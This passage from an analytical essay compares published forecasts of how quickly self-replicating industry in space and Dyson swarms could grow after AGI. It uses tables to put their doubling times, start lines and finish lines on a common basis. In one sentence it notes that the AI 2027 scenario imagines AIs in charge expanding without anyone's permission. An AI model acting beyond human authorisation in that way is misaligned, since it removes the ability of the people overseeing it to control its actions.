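The growth on Earth is far more ambitious. Covering all land with Binder's panels would take about eight doublings of today's energy use. To come near that between early 2028 and early 2030, robot industry would have to double about every three months from the start. That is faster than Binder expects even after companies redesign production, and it leaves no time for the slow start in his model. The scenario's argument for its faster growth is that a car factory makes its own weight in cars within a year and that some insects and plants double within weeks, but neither comparison shows how to avoid the slow start.

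#### Later revisions and a slower story

Alexander described *AI 2027* as roughly an "80th percentile fast scenario", meaning he saw about a one in five chance of events moving at least that quickly. Kokotajlo's median for the start of an intelligence explosion moved from 2027 to 2028 while the team was writing, and other members had later medians. In November 2025 the team added a note explaining that 2027 had been their most likely year for AGI, not their median.

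The team's forecasts have since shifted back towards the original date. These revisions change the predicted calendar dates for space industry, but not how long it is predicted to take after AI arrives.

*A 2032 Takeoff Story* (2025) puts the decisive advances in AI several years later. In its scenario for 2028 to 2030, AI accounts for about 1% of the economy, and household robots are about as reliable and widespread as Waymo's driverless taxis were in 2025, when they ran in a handful of cities. China is five times ahead in robots, energy and talent, but five times behind in capital and computing power.

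A later takeoff could shorten the interval between AGI and space industry. If AGI arrives in 2027, there will be few robots, and factories will have to make more first. If it arrives in 2032, after several years of growing demand, there may be millions of robots and a much larger supply of gearboxes. Starting with eight times as many robots would remove three doublings from the wait. The first large space factories could therefore be only two or three years apart in two scenarios whose AGI dates are five years apart.

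#### What a scenario can show

Scenarios are useful for checking whether a sequence of events fits together. An author who writes down dates has to say which machines exist when the rockets launch, and readers can compare the implied growth with data, as above. *AI 2027* also raises the possibility, which growth models leave out, that the AIs in charge would not need anyone's permission to expand.

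A scenario cannot show how likely its sequence of events is. A story with ten steps, each 80% likely if the previous ones have happened, has an 11% chance of happening as told. Yet each added detail tends to make a story more convincing. Kokotajlo and colleagues call accurate prediction here an impossible task, and think that AI progress during 2027 could plausibly be up to five times faster or slower than they describe. The part of their story about space also depends on earlier guesses about robots, politics and war.

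### What AI leaders and governments expect

The heads of the largest AI companies have talked about space in similar but looser terms. In his June 2025 essay *The Gentle Singularity*, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that by 2035 people might go from solving high-energy physics one year to "beginning space colonization the next year". He also described robots that run the whole supply chain, from mining to building more robots, once people have made the first million in the ordinary way. Binder's model has the same loop, but Altman gave no doubling time.

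Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, told *Wired* the same month that if AGI goes well, it should lead to an era in which people travel to the stars and colonise the galaxy. He added, "I think that will begin to happen in 2030." It isn't clear whether "that" meant space travel or the wider era of abundance. Even if he meant space travel, "begin" is a loose milestone that a few successful test flights could meet.

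Both men know a great deal about how fast AI is improving, but have no special knowledge of mining or refining in a vacuum. They also run companies that benefit when investors expect enormous growth. Their remarks are best read as a sign that expansion into space within a decade or so is a normal topic at AI companies.

Governments seem to take rapid space expansion much less seriously. William MacAskill has observed that the people who could govern space consider it very unlikely within the next 10 to 30 years. Their view is weak evidence about speed, since most of them are probably thinking of today's launch costs and human crews, not self-replicating factories. But it could affect when growth starts. Officials who do not expect a rush have little reason to write rules for one, so the first factories might meet few legal obstacles. Officials could also react to a sudden rush by banning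 it.

### How independent the judgements are

Agreement among forecasters is weaker evidence when they start from the same sources. Kokotajlo and Stone both based their Dyson swarm estimates on Armstrong and Sandberg's calculation. The car factory and insect examples in *AI 2027* also appear in Shulman's interviews and in Forethought's work on the industrial explosion.

There are few other sources to start from. When Epoch AI looked for detailed engineering work on such projects, its most striking example was also Armstrong and Sandberg's paper, which makes no specific assumptions about AI workers.

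An error in one of these sources can therefore spread to several estimates, as can a common misreading, such as mistaking Armstrong and Sandberg's five-year lag for a doubling time.

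## The estimates compared on the same start and finish lines

The published estimates end at events as different as a factory's first million tonnes of output and the dismantling of a planet. Using the same start and finish for all of them separates disagreement about how fast machines can multiply from differences in the period each estimate covers.

### Five finish lines

The first finish line is a factory off the Earth that makes some of its own equipment. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* says NASA's 100-tonne lunar seed would need 1.7 MW, so the seed can represent this line in both tonnes and watts. If later equipment used as much power per tonne, a million tonnes would use 17 GW, and an industry that used as much energy as the world does today would have a mass of about 1.2 billion tonnes.

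The table shows how long growth from that first factory would take at four doubling times.

| Finish line | Power | Doublings | 10 days each | 1 month each | 1 year each | 20 years each |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First factory (100 tonnes) | 1.7 MW | 0 | | | | |
| A million tonnes of equipment | 17 GW | 13 | 4 months | 13 months | 13 years | 270 years |
| The world's present energy use | 2 × 10¹³ W | 23½ | 8 months | 2 years | 23½ years | 470 years |
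| All sunlight reaching the Earth | 1.7 × 10¹⁷ W | 36½ | 1 year | 3 years | 37 years | 730 years |
| 1% of the Sun's output | 4 × 10²⁴ W | 61 | 20 months | 5 years | 61 years | 1,200 years |

The third finish line, the world's present energy use, is about 37 doublings below the last, 1% of the Sun's output. Two estimates that stop at these different lines could therefore differ by 37 years even if both use a doubling time of one year. With a doubling time of one month, they would differ by only about three years.

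A finish line can be ambiguous even when it includes a quantity. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* describes a plan to make a million tons of solar cells on the Moon, enough to generate 500 GW. That is about 30 times the power a million tonnes of factory equipment would use, or five doublings. A 100-ton plant that never copied itself would need 6,000 years to make the cells. If the number of plants first doubled every year for 12 years, the resulting 4,096 plants could make them in another year and a half.

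The estimates also start from different sizes. Armstrong and Sandberg start with a square kilometre of panels that supplies about 3 GW, nearly 11 doublings above NASA's seed.

### The published estimates side by side

The science video channel Kurzgesagt suggests that about 60 doublings would surround the Sun with solar panels, and that this could be finished within a decade if the collectors took a month to build. Sixty doublings at a month each take five years, so a decade leaves some time for delays.

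The other source is *AI Timelines*, a 2023 dialogue between Ajeya Cotra, Daniel Kokotajlo and the AI forecaster Ege Erdil. Each gave a date for when AI could replace 99% of current fully remote jobs, and another for when humanity or its descendants would use 1,000 times as much energy as now. Kokotajlo put the energy date about four years after the jobs date. Erdil's median for the energy date was 2177.

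In the table, the common start is a first factory the size of NASA's seed, and the common finish is space power equal to the world's present energy use. The figures in the last column are not published in the sources. They are calculated by applying each source's growth rate to the common start and finish, assuming that imports do not limit growth. The exception is Metzger and colleagues' figure, which counts from their first, smaller landing. Blank cells mean the source gives no figure and no good basis for calculating one.

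| Estimate | Clock starts | Clock stops | Doubling time | Closure | Stated result | Converted result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradbury, with nanotechnology | Million-tonne seed at work | Mercury dismantled | 5½ hours | | 11 days | 5 days |
| *The AI Industrial Explosion*, power supply only | | | 10 days to a month | | Energy supply could double within weeks | 8 months to 2 years |
| Kurzgesagt | 1 km² of collectors | Sun surrounded | 1 month | | Within a decade | 2 years |
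| *AI 2027* | Superintelligence, early 2028 | Trillions of tonnes launched by 2035 | | | 7 years | Under 5 years |
| Armstrong and Sandberg | 1 km² of panels on Mercury | Mercury dismantled | 8 months, after a slow start | | 31 years | 18 years |
| Metzger and colleagues, fast case | First lunar landing | US energy use passed | 7½ months, from the fifth generation | 100% by the sixth generation | 11 years after the fifth generation | 22 years |
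| Binder, whole economy | AGI | | 1 to 2 years | | Output doubles about yearly after a slow start | 23 to 47 years, if space industry grew as fast |
| Freitas and Gilbreath | 100-tonne seed lands | A million tonnes of output a year | 17 to 24 months | 100%, as a design goal | 10 working years (20 calendar years) | 32 to 47 years |
| Smith | Swarm starts powering its own growth | The world's 2019 energy use delivered to Earth | 17 months | | 47 years | 34 years |
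| Elvis and Milligan | Large mines already in space | An eighth of the Solar System's resources used | 20 years | | 400 years | 470 years |
| Stone | Construction starts | Full Dyson swarm | | | 20 to 60 years | |
| Kokotajlo, in *AI Timelines* | AI can do 99% of remote jobs | 1,000 times present energy use | | | 4 years | |
| Erdil, in *AI Timelines* | 2023 | 1,000 times present energy use | | | 2177 | |
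| will_aldred's Metaculus question | AGI | Dyson swarm under construction | | | 0.3% chance within 5 years | |

Five of the converted results fall between 18 and 47 years: those based on Armstrong and Sandberg, Metzger and colleagues, Binder, Freitas and Gilbreath, and Smith. Their doubling times are all between seven and a half months and two years, so most of the apparent difference between the original estimates came from their start and finish lines. This agreement is weaker evidence than five independent measurements would be, because two of the growth rates rest on assumed figures (Freitas and Gilbreath's one-year replication time and Armstrong and Sandberg's five-year lag) and Binder's describes industry on Earth.

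Aligning the estimates can also reveal a disagreement. Armstrong and Sandberg estimate that a Dyson swarm would take 31 years to build, and Smith estimates 47. Measured between the same start and finish lines, Smith's industry takes almost twice as long as theirs, mainly because he assumes that each kilogram of collector takes far more energy to make.

Only the two lunar engineering studies give a figure for manufacturing closure, the share of its own materials and parts that a factory can make. According to *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, NASA's team aimed for a factory that made all of them, including computer chips, which a seven-ton plant would produce. The fastest estimates need closure at least that complete but give no method for achieving it. At 95% closure with constant deliveries from Earth, growth to the world's present energy use could take centuries, even if the machines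 could double every ten days.

### What accounts for the spread

Excluding nanotechnology, the doubling times range from about 10 days to about 20 years, a factor of about 700. The choice of finish line has a much smaller effect, a factor of 4.6, because reaching 1% of the Sun's output takes 61 doublings and reaching a million tonnes takes 13. Multiplying the two factors gives a spread of about 3,300 times, from four months to 1,200 years.

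Because the factors multiply, it makes sense to divide up the spread by their logarithms:

share of the spread = log(factor) ÷ log(3,300)

| What differs | Factor | Share of the spread |
|---|---|---|
| Power supply alone (10 days) or a whole robot economy (1 year) | 36 | 44% |
| A robot economy (1 year) or ordinary growth (20 years) | 20 | 37% |
| A million tonnes or 1% of the Sun's output | 4.6 | 19% |

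The largest share of the difference is between two figures that Binder calculated, 10 days for a power supply alone and one year for every industry. Many industries could grow quickly on their own. *The AI Industrial Explosion* estimates that in an electrified version of today's economy, with robots doing the work, the machine-tool industry could make enough machine tools to replace itself in about four weeks, while solar power would need 1.6 years to produce the energy needed to replace itself. With much better solar power, machine tools and steel would become the limit.

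The second share reflects whether robots replace human labour. The 20-year doubling time is a reasonable forecast if advanced AI is not used in factories, or if governments prevent rapid growth. Excluding that estimate, the doubling times range from 10 days to about two years, a factor of about 70.

#### How a delay narrows the range

The comparison so far counts from the point when a factory is working off the Earth. Counting from AGI instead adds the time it takes to get that factory running. The table shows the time needed to reach the world's present energy use with delays of five and 20 years added.

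| Doubling time | No delay | 5-year delay | 20-year delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 days | 8 months | 5½ years | 20½ years |
| 1 month | 2 years | 7 years | 22 years |
| 1 year | 23½ years | 28½ years | 43½ years |
| 2 years | 47 years | 52 years | 67 years |
| 20 years | 470 years | 475 years | 490 years |

Without a delay, the slowest result is about 700 times the fastest. A five-year delay cuts this ratio to about 84, and a 20-year delay cuts it to 24. If we also leave out ordinary growth, the results in the five-year column range from five and a half to 52 years, a factor of about nine.

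Making the fastest machines faster would hardly change these totals. *The AI Industrial Explosion* calculates that if every material took only the minimum energy thermodynamics allows, the energy payback time of the 1,000 km solar system with batteries would fall from 10.4 days to 3.4. A threefold cut in a 10-day doubling time would save about five months, less than half the time saved by shortening the delay from five years to four.

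At one doubling a year, the choice of finish line changes the total time more than the choice of delay does. Moving the finish line from a million tonnes to 1% of the Sun's output adds 48 years, while the two delays in the table differ by 15 years.

Few authors estimate the delay. Armstrong and Sandberg think a major government could plausibly set up a small mining operation on Mercury with today's technology, though at great cost. They don't say how long this would take, or how much longer it would take to automate the mine completely.

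### Two schedules that nearly agree

Metzger and colleagues seem much more cautious than Armstrong and Sandberg. In Metzger's lunar study, industry reaches a billion times US energy use about 43 years after the first landing. That is still less than 1/100,000 of the Sun's output. Armstrong and Sandberg estimate that a complete Dyson swarm would be working after about 36 years.

Most of the difference comes from the starting points. Metzger and colleagues begin with 7.7 tonnes of equipment that uses about 64 kW. Their industry would take about 14 years to reach 3 GW, the power Armstrong and Sandberg start with. If it then kept tripling every year, it could match the output of the complete swarm in another 35 years, one year less than Armstrong and Sandberg allow.

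The schedules still differ along the way. Starting from 3 GW, the lunar industry would take about eight years to reach the world's present energy use, and the Mercury project about 11, because its five-year lag slows early growth. Neither schedule shows that such growth can continue until a Dyson swarm is built. But someone who accepts one growth rate has little reason to reject the other as too fast or too slow.

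### Kokotajlo and Erdil

The disagreement in *AI Timelines* does not disappear in the same way, because Kokotajlo and Erdil answered the same two questions. Using 1,000 times as much energy takes about ten doublings. Energy use would have to double about every five months to meet Kokotajlo's four years, even if growth began immediately. Erdil's date of 2177 is 154 years after the dialogue, which allows about 15 years per doubling.

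One reader of the dialogue gave a thousandfold increase within 10 to 20 years less than a 0.1% chance. This reader listed historical figures in *AI Timelines* in which world energy use doubled in 18 years at its fastest, between 1960 and 1978. Erdil's date is close to the one that growth at that rate would produce. But his date is a median, so it doesn't imply that he expected steady growth. He might have expected a rapid boom in some futures and none in others, and a substantial chance of no boom would push the median far into the future.

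Erdil also expected AI to take longer to arrive, which explains part of the gap. But even if AI could not do the remote jobs until 2075, about a century would remain before 2177. Kokotajlo and Erdil proposed testing their views on AI itself by whether AI assistants could replace the engineers Kokotajlo would need to run his machine-learning experiments. Kokotajlo thought this would probably happen within four years, while Erdil thought it would probably take more than 15. Binder wrote in August 2026 that researchers at the leading AI companies had largely stopped writing their own code, which favours Kokotajlo's view. This is evidence about when AI will be able to do the remote jobs, but much weaker evidence about how quickly energy use would grow afterwards.

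Another reader asked Kokotajlo why the growth would take as long as four years. He answered that AI would probably become able to do nearly all jobs, including physical ones, within a year of being able to do the remote ones, but that actually automating those jobs would take longer. His start line therefore comes before most of the robots exist, and the four years include building them.

The sceptical reader argued mainly that people take five to ten years to build a medium or large power plant, and that AGI could not build an individual plant much faster. This is a good objection to rapid growth in nuclear power, but it applies poorly to solar film that robots roll out across the ground. A reply in *AI Timelines* argued that far more intelligent designers could create a faster-growing economy, making large-scale fusion or even Dyson spheres plausible within five years of AGI unless policy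 restricted growth. The reply gave no design or doubling time.

Binder's figures fall between the two forecasts, but much closer to Kokotajlo's. If the first two doublings of electricity took six years, as he estimates, and the next eight took a year each, energy use would grow a thousandfold in about 14 years. The last two doublings would need more power than his panels could supply from all the Earth's land, so some of the growth would probably have to happen over the oceans or in space. The economy could finish in four years, as Kokotajlo expects, only if it skipped most of the slow start and then doubled more than twice a year. It would take a century after AI can do the work only if it ran into a lasting obstacle that Binder's model leaves out, such as a ban, a lack of demand or a job that robots can't learn.
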